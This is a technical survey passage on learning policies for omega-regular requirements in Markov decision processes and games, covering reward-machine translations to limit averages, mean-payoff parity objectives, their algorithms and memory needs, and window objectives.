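The machine has only one more memory state than the automaton. The rewards along every run are eventually constant, so every run has a limit average of 0 or 1. All three objectives called "limit average" therefore agree, as they did for the latching machines. Le and colleagues also show how to build a version in polynomial time by choosing one simple component inside each of the largest accepting components.

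### When the possible transitions are unknown

A designer who does not know which transitions are possible cannot list the end components in advance. The general machine therefore works them out during the run. Its memory holds the automaton state, a flag that is either up or down, and the set E of all product transitions that have occurred so far. At each step, it applies the construction above to the graph formed by E:

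- The reward is 1 if the flag is up and the current state belongs to an accepting simple end component of this graph. Otherwise it is 0.
- If the agent departs from the assigned action by a transition that is already in E, the flag goes down.
- If a transition is not yet in E, the machine adds it and raises the flag.

The graph can be misleading while E is incomplete. Suppose the robot has to stay at the charger from some step on, but each step there has a 1% chance of knocking it into the hall. After one step in which the robot stays put, E contains a loop at the charger and no transition out, so the machine gives a reward of 1 per step for staying. When the robot lands in the hall, the new transition is added to E and the loop no longer qualifies for the reward.

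Departing from the assigned actions therefore can't have permanent consequences, unlike in the simpler machine. The robot might leave the unreliable charger by a route it has used before, which lowers the flag, and then find a second charger where it can stay forever. Its first transition there raises the flag again, and the rewards resume.

The general machine also solves the problem from the second section in which no fixed bonus was large enough. There, action a succeeded with probability 0.99 and action b with certainty, but b averaged only 0.1 because its side trips were rare. Under the general machine, b has reward 0 until the first side trip, which happens after about 10,000 steps. Soon afterwards E contains the whole pattern, and every later step has reward 1, even when the agent stays put. Action b therefore scores 1 and action a scores 0.99, and b would still score 1 if side trips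 were a million times rarer.

### Two inequalities

Write Avg(π) for the limit average of a policy π under the general machine, and Sat(π) for the probability that π meets the requirement. The proof rests on two inequalities (Lemma 14), which hold in every finite MDP:

1. Avg(π) ≤ Sat(π) for every policy π.
2. For every policy π there is a policy π′ with Sat(π) ≤ Avg(π′).

The proof of the first inequality uses the fact that E can grow only finitely many times. The rewards are therefore eventually constant, and Avg(π) is the probability that a run has average 1. A run with average 1 eventually follows the assigned actions of one simple component of E forever. With probability 1, every transition that these actions can cause occurs at some point. The component is then closed in the real environment as well as in the graph of E, and the run meets the requirement.

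For the second, let π′ copy π until the run first enters an accepting simple end component of the real environment, and then follow the actions of that component. Almost every run of π that meets the requirement enters such a component, and π′ enters one with the same probability because the two policies agree until then. The run has not visited these states before, so its first step there is a new transition and raises the flag. Once E contains the whole component, every step has reward 1. The agent may not know enough to follow π′, but the proof only requires that it exists.

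Together the inequalities imply that the best limit average equals the best probability v of meeting the requirement. If a learner finds only a near-optimal policy π, with Avg(π) within ε of the best, then Sat(π) ≥ Avg(π) ≥ v − ε. For example, if the best probability is 0.9, a policy with an average of 0.88 meets the requirement with probability at least 0.88.

### Policies that succeed but score 0

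A policy can meet the requirement with certainty and still have a limit average of 0. In the two-state example, suppose the agent loops at s₀ once before its first visit to s₁, twice before the second, three times before the third, and so on. It visits s₁ infinitely often, but it keeps departing from the assigned actions, so its score is 0. Even a policy that visits s₁ every third step scores 0.

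The machine can even rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin at the start and then either alternates between the states forever or loops at s₀ forever. It meets the requirement with probability 1/2 but scores 0.5, more than either of the policies that always meet it. The translation guarantees only that any policy that maximizes the score also maximizes the probability of meeting the requirement.

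No finite reward machine could classify every run correctly here, even with the states as input. The agent can loop at s₀ for any length of time, so the argument with growing gaps from the previous section still applies, and no threshold accepts exactly the runs that visit s₁ infinitely often. The translation avoids this problem because it only has to identify some of the best policies, so a low average is no evidence that an agent violates the requirement.

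### Size and learnability

The general machine can be enormous. For an environment with 10 states and 4 actions and an automaton with 2 states, the product has up to 10 × 2 × 4 × 10 = 800 transitions, so there are up to 2⁸⁰⁰ possible sets E. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, three memory states are enough. Recording E during a single run is easy, since it changes at most 800 times, but a learner may have to estimate separate values for every set it encounters.

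Since E never shrinks, the product also has parts that the agent can never return to once it leaves. Most convergence proofs for average-reward learning assume that there are no such parts. Le and colleagues give an algorithm that converges without this assumption (Theorem 16), which solves another open problem of Alur and colleagues.

The algorithm works in rounds k = 1, 2, 3, …. In round k it solves a discounted problem with discount factor 1 − 1/k to within an error of 1/k, failing with probability at most 1/k². The expected number of failed rounds is therefore at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so almost surely only finitely many rounds fail. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the discounted value of a memoryless policy times (1 − γ) approaches the policy's limit average. The product has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a gap between the best limit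 average and the next best. Once the errors are small compared with this gap, every successful round returns an exactly optimal policy.

The learner can't determine when it has reached this point, because the size of the gap depends on the unknown probabilities. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee would limit how many times an algorithm outputs a policy that is not near-optimal. This limit could depend on the size of the problem, the tolerated error and the tolerated failure probability, but not on the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm has such a guarantee for safety requirements (Theorem 9).

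The argument compares environments that look the same in any sample of a given size. Suppose a robot can stay in room 1 or move permanently to room 2. In one environment, room 1 is safe and each step in room 2 has a 1-in-10-million chance of an accident. In the other, the rooms are swapped. The robot's probability of staying safe forever is 1 if it chooses the safe room and 0 if it doesn't. But in either environment, it has at least a 90% chance of seeing no accident in a million steps, in which case it can't tell which room is safe. More data would help here, but a smaller accident probability would bring the problem back.

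The latching machine encodes the safety requirement exactly as a limit average. Learning for this requirement has no PAC guarantee, so learning for limit averages has none either. Learners can have finite guarantees if they start with extra information, such as a bound on how long a policy's running average takes to get close to its limit.

### Absolute liveness and learning without resets

In a March 2026 article, Kazemi and colleagues study agents that learn from a single unbroken run, without being reset after a mistake. To make this learning possible, they restrict both the requirement and the environment.

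The requirement has to be an absolute liveness requirement, which means that at least one label sequence meets it, and any sequence that meets it still does after any finite sequence is added to the front. Ordinary liveness is weaker. For example, "a holds at the first step, or b occurs at some step" is live, because b can still occur after any finite beginning. But it isn't an absolute liveness requirement, because a sequence that starts with a and never contains b no longer meets it if a new first step with neither a nor b is added.

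Absolute liveness is weaker than prefix independence, although the article's introduction treats them as the same. "Eventually b" is an absolute liveness requirement, since adding steps at the start of a sequence cannot remove a b. But it is not prefix independent, because if b occurs only at step 3, deleting the first three steps makes the sequence fail. Neither adding nor deleting steps at the start affects whether a sequence satisfies a recurrence or persistence requirement.

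Kazemi and colleagues point out that "eventually φ" is an absolute liveness requirement for every satisfiable requirement φ, so their method can handle the eventual version of any such requirement. But the eventual version of a safety requirement is much weaker than the original. "Never on the stairs" becomes "from some time step on, never on the stairs", which permits any finite number of visits to the stairs.

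The environment has to be communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. The agent can therefore recover from any mistake, and the best probability of meeting an absolute liveness requirement is either 0 or 1 (Lemma 5.2). If success is possible, the agent can reach the part of the product where it succeeds with certainty, and nothing that happened earlier can prevent the requirement from being met. The communicating assumption excludes environments like the one in the impossibility proof of Alur and colleagues, where a risky action could lead to a dead end.

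The product may still not be communicating even if the environment is. Consider the requirement "eventually always a, or eventually always not a". The automaton is nondeterministic, so the agent chooses among its transitions and thereby commits to one of the two alternatives. It cannot switch later, so part of the product becomes unreachable. Kazemi and colleagues add a reset action that returns the automaton to its initial state and leaves the environment unchanged. A reset has a negative reward c, each accepting transition of the automaton has reward 1, and everything else has reward 0.

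Resets do not make failing runs count as successes. If a run has finitely many resets and infinitely many accepting transitions, the part after the last reset meets the requirement on its own. The whole run then meets the requirement too, by absolute liveness.

If the penalty is large enough, every memoryless policy on the product that achieves the best average also maximises the probability of meeting the requirement (Lemma 4.4). How large it must be depends on the environment. Suppose the robot must either stay at the charger from some step on or visit the office infinitely often. At the charger, passers-by knock it away with probability 0.001 per step, and a round trip to the office takes 100 steps. The robot can announce that it will stay at the charger, collect about 1,000 rewards before someone knocks it away, reset, and repeat. With a penalty of c = −150, this policy averages about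 0.85 and never meets the requirement, while regular trips to the office meet it and average 0.01. The office becomes the better choice only when c is below about −990. If passers-by are ten times rarer, the penalty has to be about ten times larger.

The guarantee also excludes policies with infinite memory. If a must hold from some step on, such a policy can leave a and reset at ever longer intervals. This violates the requirement, but the penalties are too rare to lower the average, as with the parked robot in the previous section. The guarantee for the machine of Le and colleagues covers all policies and all transition probabilities.

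The machine of Kazemi and colleagues is much smaller, because it only has to follow the automaton. It also works with existing algorithms for communicating environments. They use Differential Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, u) of the relative value of each action u in each product state s, and an estimate r̄ of the best average reward. After a step with reward r that leads to s′, it computes the error

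δ = r − r̄ + maxᵤ′ Q(s′, u′) − Q(s, u).

It then adds αδ to Q(s, u) and ηαδ to r̄, where α and η are small positive numbers. The estimate r̄ converges to the best average if the product is communicating, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and some further technical conditions hold.

*Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, introduced the method for communicating environments only. For prefix-independent requirements, Kazemi and colleagues later extended it to weakly communicating environments, which may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy.

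### Experiments

Kazemi and colleagues tested their method on ten benchmarks with 4 to 2,592 environment states. They compared it with two methods based on discounted rewards. One is the method by Hahn and colleagues from the start of this section. The other, from *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2020), uses different discount factors in different states.

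In the first experiment, no method could reset the environment. For each method and benchmark, Kazemi and colleagues drew 200 random combinations of settings, such as learning rates and reset penalties, and trained for 10 million steps with each. On many benchmarks, every policy learned by the two older methods met the requirement with probability 0. The new method found policies that met it with probability 1 on every benchmark, though not with every combination of settings. The experiment mainly confirms that the older methods need resets.

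In the second experiment, the two older methods could reset the environment. Kazemi and colleagues tuned all settings by hand and used a model checker to confirm that the learned policies were optimal. The table shows the average training time over five runs, in seconds:

| Benchmark | Environment states | Product states | Kazemi et al., no resets | Hahn et al., with resets | Bozkurt et al., with resets |
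|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adverse | 202 | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| frozenSmall | 16 | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| frozenLarge | 64 | 256 | 4.07 | 3.88 | 8.79 |
| windy | 123 | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| windyStoch | 130 | 390 | 2.97 | 3.91 | 2.53 |
| grid5x5 | 25 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| ishift | 4 | 29 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| doublegrid | 1,296 | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC2 | 72 | 288 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
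| busyRingMC4 | 2,592 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

Kazemi and colleagues call their method competitive, and it was the fastest on three benchmarks, by a factor of ten on frozenSmall. But it was the slowest on the two largest, taking about five times as long as the fastest method on doublegrid. The penalty c also needed tuning. The default of −1 was enough on eight benchmarks, but doublegrid used −2 and adverse −150. The training times are identical to those in the 2022 paper. All the benchmarks are small enough for the learner to store a separate value for every state-action pair.

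## Mean-payoff parity: an average combined with a recurrence condition

The reward machines of the previous section use the whole limit average to express a temporal requirement. Every policy with the top score meets the requirement, but the score doesn't show how efficiently it does so. Researchers in verification usually express what must keep happening as a parity condition and how well the system should do as a limit average, and they impose both on the same run.

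Suppose a server must eventually respond to every request. A server that takes a year to respond meets this requirement, and so does one that sends responses constantly, even when there are no requests. Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009) use this example in *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* to argue that a designer will prefer some correct systems to others. They work on synthesis, the automatic construction of a system from its specification. They measure quality by a list of limit averages in order of importance, where a later average matters only between systems that tie on the earlier ones. They add a parity condition for liveness requirements.

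A designer could instead tighten the specification until only the preferred behaviour meets it. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) points out that this is possible in a small example but tedious and error-prone in larger ones, and that the specification then prescribes how the system should work as well as what it should do.

In *Mean-Payoff Parity Games*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński (2005) were, to their knowledge, the first to study general parity conditions together with limit averages. They had in mind systems with both fairness assumptions and limited resources, such as power or buffer space. *Faster Algorithms for Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Svozil, 2017) mentions a later use in concurrent programs, where an algorithm chooses how to synchronise threads with locks. The parity condition covers correctness, such as the absence of data races,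 and the average measures speed.

### A score and a conjunction

The mean-payoff parity score of a run is its limit average if the run meets the parity condition, and −∞ if it does not. The other common form is a yes-or-no objective, which a run satisfies if it meets the parity condition and has a limit average of at least η (or more than η). Many papers define the parity condition by the lowest recurring priority instead of the highest, but renumbering the priorities converts one convention into the other.

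For a single run, the two forms agree, since the score is at least η exactly when the run meets both conditions. They differ once chance is involved. If a policy violates the parity condition with probability one in a million, its expected score is −∞, the same as that of a policy that always violates it. If no policy is certain to satisfy the parity condition, every policy has an expected score of −∞, so the expected score cannot rank them, but the probability of meeting both conditions still can.

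A parity condition can greatly lower the best limit average. Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 per step in the office and 0 elsewhere. Without a parity condition, the best limit average is 1, because the robot can keep trying until it reaches the office and then stay there. The condition from the first section requires it to visit the charger infinitely often and the stairs only finitely often. To keep working in the office, the robot would have to drive back after every charge, and with a 10% chance of a slip each time, it would almost surely end up on the stairs infinitely often. It can therefore make only finitely many trips to the office, so the best limit average is 0.

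### Recurrence without a rate

Kazemi and colleagues give a simple example of how the two parts pull against each other. In state s₀, the agent can stay for a reward of 1 per step, or make a two-step excursion to s₁ and back for a reward of 0. It must visit s₁ infinitely often. Staying in s₀ forever has the highest average but violates the requirement. If the agent stays for k steps between excursions, it collects k rewards in k + 2 steps, so its score is

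k/(k + 2).

This is 0.8 for k = 8 and 0.99 for k = 198. To come within ε of 1, the agent needs k ≥ 2/ε − 2.

No fixed k gives a score of 1, but the agent can achieve it by spacing the excursions further and further apart. Suppose it stays for 1 step before the first excursion, 2 before the second, 3 before the third and so on. After K rounds, it has collected a total reward of K(K + 1)/2 in K(K + 5)/2 steps, so its average is (K + 1)/(K + 5). This is about 0.96 after 100 rounds and 0.996 after 1,000, and it tends to 1 as K grows.

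A policy with finite memory cannot do this. Its runs settle in a recurrent class, where s₁ has some positive frequency f, so the average is at most 1 − f. If an agent following a deterministic policy with M memory modes stays in s₀ for M steps in a row, some mode repeats, and the agent then stays forever. It can therefore stay for at most M − 1 steps between excursions, which gives a score of at most (M − 1)/(M + 1), or about 0.82 with ten modes.

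Chatterjee and colleagues' original 2005 example has the same structure. From a central vertex with reward 10, the agent can visit a neighbour with reward 10 or one with reward 2, and it must visit the second neighbour infinitely often. With k visits to the first for every visit to the second, the average is 10 − 4/(k + 1). The best value is again the limit as k grows, 10, and no finite-memory strategy attains it.

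A parity condition requires that the visits never stop but sets no rate for them. When the visits reduce reward, maximising the average makes them increasingly rare. Suppose visiting s₁ means testing a fire alarm. Under the optimal policy above, the tests are about 1,400 steps apart after a million steps, and the gaps keep growing. A policy that doubles its stay between tests each time is also optimal. Events whose frequency tends to zero don't affect a plain limit average, and here the best policies make the required visits that rare.

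The designer can prevent this by adding a second limit average that requires, say, s₁ to hold at one step in 1,000. The best average for the first reward is then 0.998, since each visit to s₁ takes two steps. The second average sets the long-run rate of the tests, but the gaps between tests can still grow without bound.

### How much memory a threshold needs

The difference between "at least" and "more than" is important here. In the two-state example, an average of at least 1 needs infinite memory. An average of more than 0.98 needs none if the agent may toss coins. Suppose it leaves s₀ with probability p at each step. It then stays for (1 − p)/p steps on average between excursions, so its limit average is

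(1 − p)/(1 + p).

For p = 0.01 this is about 0.9802, just above the threshold, and the agent almost surely visits s₁ infinitely often.

Dantam and Mayr prove that, in every finite MDP, if some policy meets a parity condition and has a limit average greater than 0 with probability 1, then some memoryless randomised policy does too (Theorem 3). The same holds for any threshold η, because subtracting η from every reward changes the threshold to 0.

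In the proof, the agent first heads for an end component where the highest priority is even and where it can achieve a positive average. Inside it, the agent mostly follows actions that give a good average, but takes every other permitted action with a small probability. It therefore visits every state infinitely often, including those with the highest priority. The random actions lower the average, but if they are rare enough, it stays above 0. With a threshold of "at least 0", the average may have no room to drop.

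Deterministic policies also need only finite memory for the strict threshold, but they may need exponentially many modes. In the two-state example, if the threshold is "more than 1 − 2⁻²⁰", the bound (M − 1)/(M + 1) implies that a deterministic policy needs at least 2,097,152 modes to count the steps between excursions. Each extra binary digit in the threshold doubles this number, whereas a randomised policy only needs a smaller p.

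| | MDPs | Stochastic games |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0, deterministic | Exponentially many modes | At most doubly exponentially many |
| More than 0, randomised | 1 mode | As many modes as there are distinct even priorities |
| At least 0 | Infinite memory in general | Infinite memory in general |

The table gives the memory that an agent may need to meet both conditions with probability 1. In stochastic games, coin tosses cannot replace all the memory, because the agent may have to respond to what the opponent just did. Dantam and Mayr show this with a family of turn-based games. In the smallest one, the opponent chooses between a state with priority 2 and a reward of −1 for the agent, and a state with priority 4 and a reward of −3. The agent then chooses between a state with priority 1 and a reward of 2, and a state with priority 3 and a reward of 4.

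| Opponent's choice | Agent replies with priority 1 | Agent replies with priority 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Priority 2 | Highest priority 2, total +1 | Highest priority 3, total +3 |
| Priority 4 | Highest priority 4, total −1 | Highest priority 4, total +1 |

An agent that remembers the opponent's last choice can reply to 2 with 1 and to 4 with 3. It then gains 1 per round, and the highest recurring priority is even. Now suppose the agent has forgotten the choice when it replies. If it ever chooses priority 3 with positive probability, the opponent can choose 2 forever, and 3 almost surely becomes the highest recurring priority. Otherwise, the opponent can choose 4 forever, and the agent loses 1 per round. With n even priorities, the same construction requires n memory modes, and an agent with fewer cannot guarantee any positive probability of success.

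That number of modes is also always enough. Dantam and Mayr's strategy changes mode at random with a small probability at each step, so it can pursue a good average for a long time before turning to another goal, without counting.

Requiring several averages to be positive at once makes games harder. Another family of games by Dantam and Mayr has 6k states and 2k averages. The opponent makes k two-way choices, and the agent has to copy all of them. Even a randomised agent needs 2ᵏ modes, which is 1,024 for a game with 60 states. In MDPs, one mode is still enough, with or without a parity condition.

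### A recursive algorithm for games

*Mean-Payoff Parity Games* also gives the first algorithm for these games, in which an agent and an opponent move a token along the edges of a finite graph. The algorithm relies on optimal strategies having a simple form, even when they need infinite memory. The agent plays for a high average, makes a short detour to satisfy the parity condition, and repeats this with ever longer stretches between detours.

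In 2017, Chatterjee and colleagues described a threshold version, which finds all vertices from which the agent can guarantee both the parity condition and an average of at least η. The algorithm uses attractors. A player's attractor to a set of vertices consists of all vertices from which that player can force the token into the set.

If the highest priority in the game is even, the agent wants to keep visiting it:

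1. Compute the agent's attractor to the vertices with the highest priority, and set it aside. The remaining vertices form a smaller game with fewer priorities, which the algorithm solves recursively.
2. If the opponent wins the smaller game from some vertices, it also wins the full game from them, because the agent cannot leave the smaller game. Delete these vertices and the opponent's attractor to them, and start again.
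3. Otherwise, ignore the priorities and solve the whole remaining game for the average alone. Delete the vertices where the agent cannot reach η, together with the opponent's attractor to them, and start again.
4. If there is nothing to delete, the agent wins from every remaining vertex.

The strategy behind the last step proceeds in rounds. In round i, the agent forces a visit to the highest priority, then plays to maximize the average for i steps. If the token moves into the smaller game, the agent follows its winning strategy there. Forcing each visit takes a bounded number of steps while the rounds grow longer, so the visits do not lower the limit average.

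If the highest priority is odd, the agent must eventually stop visiting it. The algorithm sets aside the opponent's attractor to that priority and solves the rest recursively. The agent also wins the full game from any vertex where it wins the smaller game, because the opponent cannot leave the smaller game. The algorithm removes these vertices and the agent's attractor to them, and repeats until it finds no more winning vertices for the agent. The opponent wins from all the vertices that remain.

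For a game with n vertices, m edges, d priorities and whole-number rewards between −W and W, the running time for thresholds is of order nᵈ⁻¹·m·W. The previous best bound was nᵈ⁺¹·m·W, so for a game with 100 vertices the new bound is smaller by a factor of about 10,000. Part of the improvement comes from reusing work in step 3. The algorithm for the average alone stores a number for each vertex, which can take at most about nW values. Deleting other vertices never lowers these numbers, so the algorithm can continue from the old ones after each deletion. Handling all the deletions therefore takes no more time in total than solving a single game from scratch.

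The algorithm uses binary search to find the best score instead of testing a threshold. The score is always −∞ or a fraction with a denominator of at most n, so there are finitely many candidates. The search multiplies the running time by about n·log(nW).

These bounds are not polynomial, because d is in the exponent and W is a multiplying factor. A reward of one million takes seven digits to write but multiplies the bound by a million. *A pseudo-quasi-polynomial algorithm for solving mean-payoff parity games* (Daviaud, Jurdziński and Lazić, 2018) replaces the exponential factor with a quasi-polynomial one, which grows much more slowly, but the running time still depends on the magnitude of the rewards.

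The threshold problem is in NP ∩ coNP, meaning that both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that can be checked in polynomial time. No polynomial-time algorithm for the problem is known. Finding one would also solve two older open problems, which are whether parity games and mean-payoff games can be solved in polynomial time. This is because a mean-payoff parity game is an ordinary parity game if all rewards are 0, and an ordinary mean-payoff game if all priorities are even.

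### End components in MDPs

The problem is easier in Markov decision processes (MDPs), where chance replaces the opponent. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes*, give a polynomial-time algorithm, improving on the earlier polynomial-space bound. Their algorithm handles both strict and non-strict thresholds.

They call an end component winning if its highest priority is even and some policy that stays inside it has an expected average of at least η. From any state in a winning end component, the agent can meet both conditions with probability 1 by maximizing the average for longer and longer stretches and visiting a state with the highest priority between them. Conversely, if the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component that is not winning, the run almost surely fails at least one of the conditions. The maximum probability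 of meeting both conditions is therefore the maximum probability of reaching a winning end component.

An MDP can have exponentially many end components, but the algorithm does not have to check them all. For each even priority i, it does the following:

1. Remove all states with a priority above i, and find the largest end components among the rest.
2. Keep those that contain a state with priority i.
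3. Compute the best average in each of these by linear programming, and discard those that fall short of η.

It is enough to check the largest end components because the agent can always move to a smaller component inside a larger one and stay there, so the larger component's best average is at least as high as the smaller one's. A final linear program computes the highest probability of reaching one of the components that remain.

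For the robot that earns 1 per step in the office, the charger has the only even priority, 2. The first step removes the stairs, which have priority 3. The robot can no longer drive to the office, since it might slip. The hall and the charger form one end component, and the office forms another, where the robot can only stay put. The second step discards the office component because it does not contain the charger. The hall and the charger have an average of 0, so no policy has a positive probability of meeting both the parity condition and a threshold above 0.

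MDPs with mean-payoff parity objectives can be solved in polynomial time. If the accumulated reward must also never fall below a fixed level, the problem is at least as hard as solving parity games, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

### Learning the best average among successful policies

The end-component method needs the transition probabilities. For learners that do not know them, Kazemi and colleagues study a lexicographic objective, which ranks policies by their probability of meeting an omega-regular requirement and breaks ties by the average of an external reward. Unlike the expected score with −∞, this objective can still rank policies when none can meet the requirement with certainty.

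They keep the assumptions of their basic method, a communicating environment and an absolute liveness requirement. Their reward machine follows an automaton for the requirement and also stores one extra bit:

- While the bit is 0, the agent collects the external reward. At every step, the bit changes to 1 with a small probability β.
- While the bit is 1, the agent receives the external reward minus a constant, which is large enough to make every reward lower than any it could get with the bit at 0. The bit returns to 0 when the agent takes an accepting transition of the automaton.
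- At any time, the agent can pay a large penalty to reset the automaton, as in the basic method, or to set the bit back to 0 without an accepting transition.

The agent thus spends most of its time earning the external reward, but every so often it has to make progress on the requirement. In the example with s₀ and s₁, it stays in s₀ until the bit changes, which takes 1/β steps on average, and then makes an excursion. Its external average is

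(1/β)/(1/β + 2) = 1/(1 + 2β),

which is about 0.98 for β = 0.01.

The penalty stops the agent from setting the bit back to avoid visiting s₁. Suppose β is 0.01 and the constant is 2. If the agent makes an excursion after every change of the bit, it collects about 100 − 4 = 96 in 102 steps, an average of 0.94. If it could set the bit back for a penalty of 1, it would collect 99 in 101 steps, an average of 0.98, and never visit s₁. With a penalty of 10, the average from setting the bit back falls to 0.89, and the excursion becomes the better choice. If the excursion took 100 steps instead of two, the penalty would have to be more than 150.

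Kazemi and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0, this method works if β is small enough and the penalty is large enough for that β (Theorem 5.3). Every memoryless policy on the product that maximises the machine's average then also maximises the probability of meeting the requirement, and its external average is within ε of the best possible. Suitable values of β and the penalty depend on the environment, which the learner does not know.

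They propose removing the remaining error by letting β shrink over time while the agent follows the policy it has learned (Theorem 5.4). The excursions then become increasingly rare, as in the infinite-memory policy with a score of 1. The theorem only requires that β tend to 0, but this is not quite enough. If β is 1/(i + 1)² at step i, the bit almost surely changes only finitely often, by the Borel–Cantelli lemma. In the two-state example, the agent stays in s₀ forever after the last excursion and violates the requirement. With β = 1/(i + 1), it keeps making excursions and its average still tends to 1.

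Kazemi and colleagues tested the method on seven environments with 2 to 28 states, without resetting them during training. Training took at most two seconds, and all the learned policies met the requirement with probability 1. The external average was 0.999 in a two-state environment where the best value is 1. In the other six, where the best value is 0, it was −0.1 in one and between −0.001 and 0.004 in the rest. The values above the optimum are presumably errors from estimating the average over finite runs.

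If the two-state environment is the example above, the default of β = 0.05 that Kazemi and colleagues list would give an average of about 0.91, not 0.999, so they may have used a smaller or shrinking β for the evaluation. They also tuned all settings by hand and did not compare the method with others on this task, so the experiments show that the construction can work but not how well it scales.

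### Single events still need memory

A parity condition depends only on what happens infinitely often, so it is prefix-independent, like the limit average. Combining the two therefore does not make single events count. Suppose the robot now earns 1 per step in the hall, and must still visit the charger infinitely often and the stairs only finitely often. An optimal policy waits in the hall for longer and longer stretches between charges and scores 1. A policy that first makes 1,000 trips to the office, with about 100 slips on the way, also scores 1.

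The designer can rule out these slips with the same kind of latch used for reward machines. In the product of robot and latch, every state after the first slip gets an odd priority and earlier states keep their priorities, so the parity condition fails on every run with a slip. More generally, a parity condition on a product with a suitable automaton can express any omega-regular requirement, including safety and reachability.

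The designer can also enforce safety by deleting actions from the model. If the robot can avoid the stairs with certainty, the designer only needs to delete every action that might lead to the stairs or to a state where the robot can no longer avoid them with certainty. In the robot's building, this removes only the drive to the office, and the robot can optimise its average over the remaining actions. If every policy carries some risk of a slip, deletion leaves the robot with no policy, so the designer has to use the latch and maximise the probability of success.

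## Objectives that constrain finite stretches of a run

A limit-average objective does not bound how long a bad stretch may last. For example, a run with reward −1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 at all other steps, has a limit average of 0, even though its running total falls without bound and no later reward offsets any of the losses. Similarly, a parity condition does not bound the time between required visits.

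A designer can rule out such runs with a window objective, which averages over bounded stretches, or with an energy condition, which limits how far the running total may fall. If a loss occurs only once, the designer can use a tie-breaking criterion to count it against a policy, or prevent it by removing actions from the model.

### Windows

*Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2013) introduced window objectives for two-player games. A window opens at every step of the run and closes as soon as the average reward since it opened reaches the threshold. The direct version of the objective requires every window to close within ℓ steps, while the prefix-independent version requires this only from some step on. A bounded version requires only that some ℓ work for the run, so the designer does not have to fix ℓ.

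Gaba and Guha (2025), in *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes*, give the example of a power plant that must deliver 10 MW on average. A plant that delivers 240 MW for one hour a day and nothing for the other 23 hours meets this requirement, but is of little use if nobody can store the energy. If each step is one hour, this plant satisfies the window mean-payoff objective with a window length of 24, but not with any shorter length.

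In the run with losses at the powers of two, a window that opens at a loss never closes at threshold 0, because no later reward is positive. The losses never stop, so the run fails both versions for every ℓ. If the only loss is at step 1, the run still fails the direct version but meets the prefix-independent one with ℓ = 1. The direct version can detect a single event without a latching machine, unless later rewards offset it in time. If a run loses 1,000 once and earns 1 at every other step, the window that opens at the loss closes after 1,001 steps.

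Window objectives limit the length of bad stretches, not the number of losses. Suppose the designer lowers the threshold from 0 to −0.01. In the run with losses at the powers of two, a window that opens at a late loss now closes after 100 steps, because one loss in 100 steps averages −0.01. The prefix-independent version with ℓ = 100 therefore accepts the run, although the losses never stop. Gaba and Guha's example is a run with one reward of −1 and one of +1, then two of each, then three of each, and so on. Its limit average is also 0, but at any threshold above −1, a window that opens at the start of a block of losses stays open for the whole block. The blocks keep growing, so no ℓ is large enough.

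### Tracking one window at a time

A new window opens at every step, but a monitor only has to track the oldest open one. Suppose the threshold is 0 and a window opens at step i and closes at step j. At any step k in between, the total since i is still negative. Since the total from i to j is at least 0, the rewards after step k and up to step j add up to more than 0. Every window that opened in between has therefore also closed by step j.

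In *Life Is Random, Time Is Not*, Brihaye, Delgrange and colleagues (2019) use this property to reduce window objectives in MDPs to simpler requirements. They add two numbers to each state, the age of the oldest open window and its total so far. A violation occurs when the age reaches ℓ and the total is still negative. The direct version requires that no violation ever occur, which is safety, while the prefix-independent version requires only that violations eventually stop, which is persistence.

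For a fixed ℓ and rational rewards, a finite automaton can therefore check either version, although finite automata cannot in general check thresholds on limit averages. The automaton can be large. If the robot's building has 4 states, rewards are whole numbers from −10 to 10, and ℓ = 100, the enlarged model has up to 4 × 101 × 1,001 = 404,404 states.

### Windows in games and under chance

A run that meets a window objective also has a limit average of at least the threshold, because from some step on it splits into short stretches that each reach it. In games, the converse almost holds. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if the agent can guarantee a limit average strictly above 0, it can also guarantee that, from some step on, every window at threshold 0 closes within

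(n − 1)(nW + 1)

steps, where n is the number of states and W the largest absolute reward. (Rewards are whole numbers here.) For n = 4 and W = 10, this is 123 steps. The agent can use a memoryless strategy under which every cycle gains at least 1. In any stretch of the run, the steps outside complete cycles lose at most (n − 1)W in total, so (n − 1)W cycles are enough to make up for them.

This connection can fail when a system behaves randomly. In an example by Brihaye and colleagues, a system loses 1, then tosses a fair coin at each step until it comes up heads, then gains 1 and starts again. Its limit average is 0. A window that opens at the loss stays open until the gain, and the wait exceeds any given ℓ with positive probability. With ℓ = 30, this happens in only about one round in 270 million, but there are infinitely many rounds, so it happens infinitely often with probability 1. The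 system therefore meets the window objective with probability 0. Raising the gain to 10 would increase the limit average to 2.25 but would not shorten the waits.

A designer who can accept occasional late windows could instead limit their frequency, by putting a limit average on violations in the enlarged model.

Brihaye and colleagues sort end components by treating chance as an opponent. In some end components the agent can meet the prefix-independent objective with probability 1, and in all others it has no chance at all. The agent's task is then to reach a good end component with the highest possible probability. The table compares the difficulty of the decision problems:

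| Objective | Games: can the agent guarantee it? | MDPs: can it reach a given probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit average | In NP ∩ coNP, no polynomial algorithm known | Polynomial |
| Windows of length ℓ from the first step | Polynomial in the model size and ℓ | In EXPTIME and PSPACE-hard |
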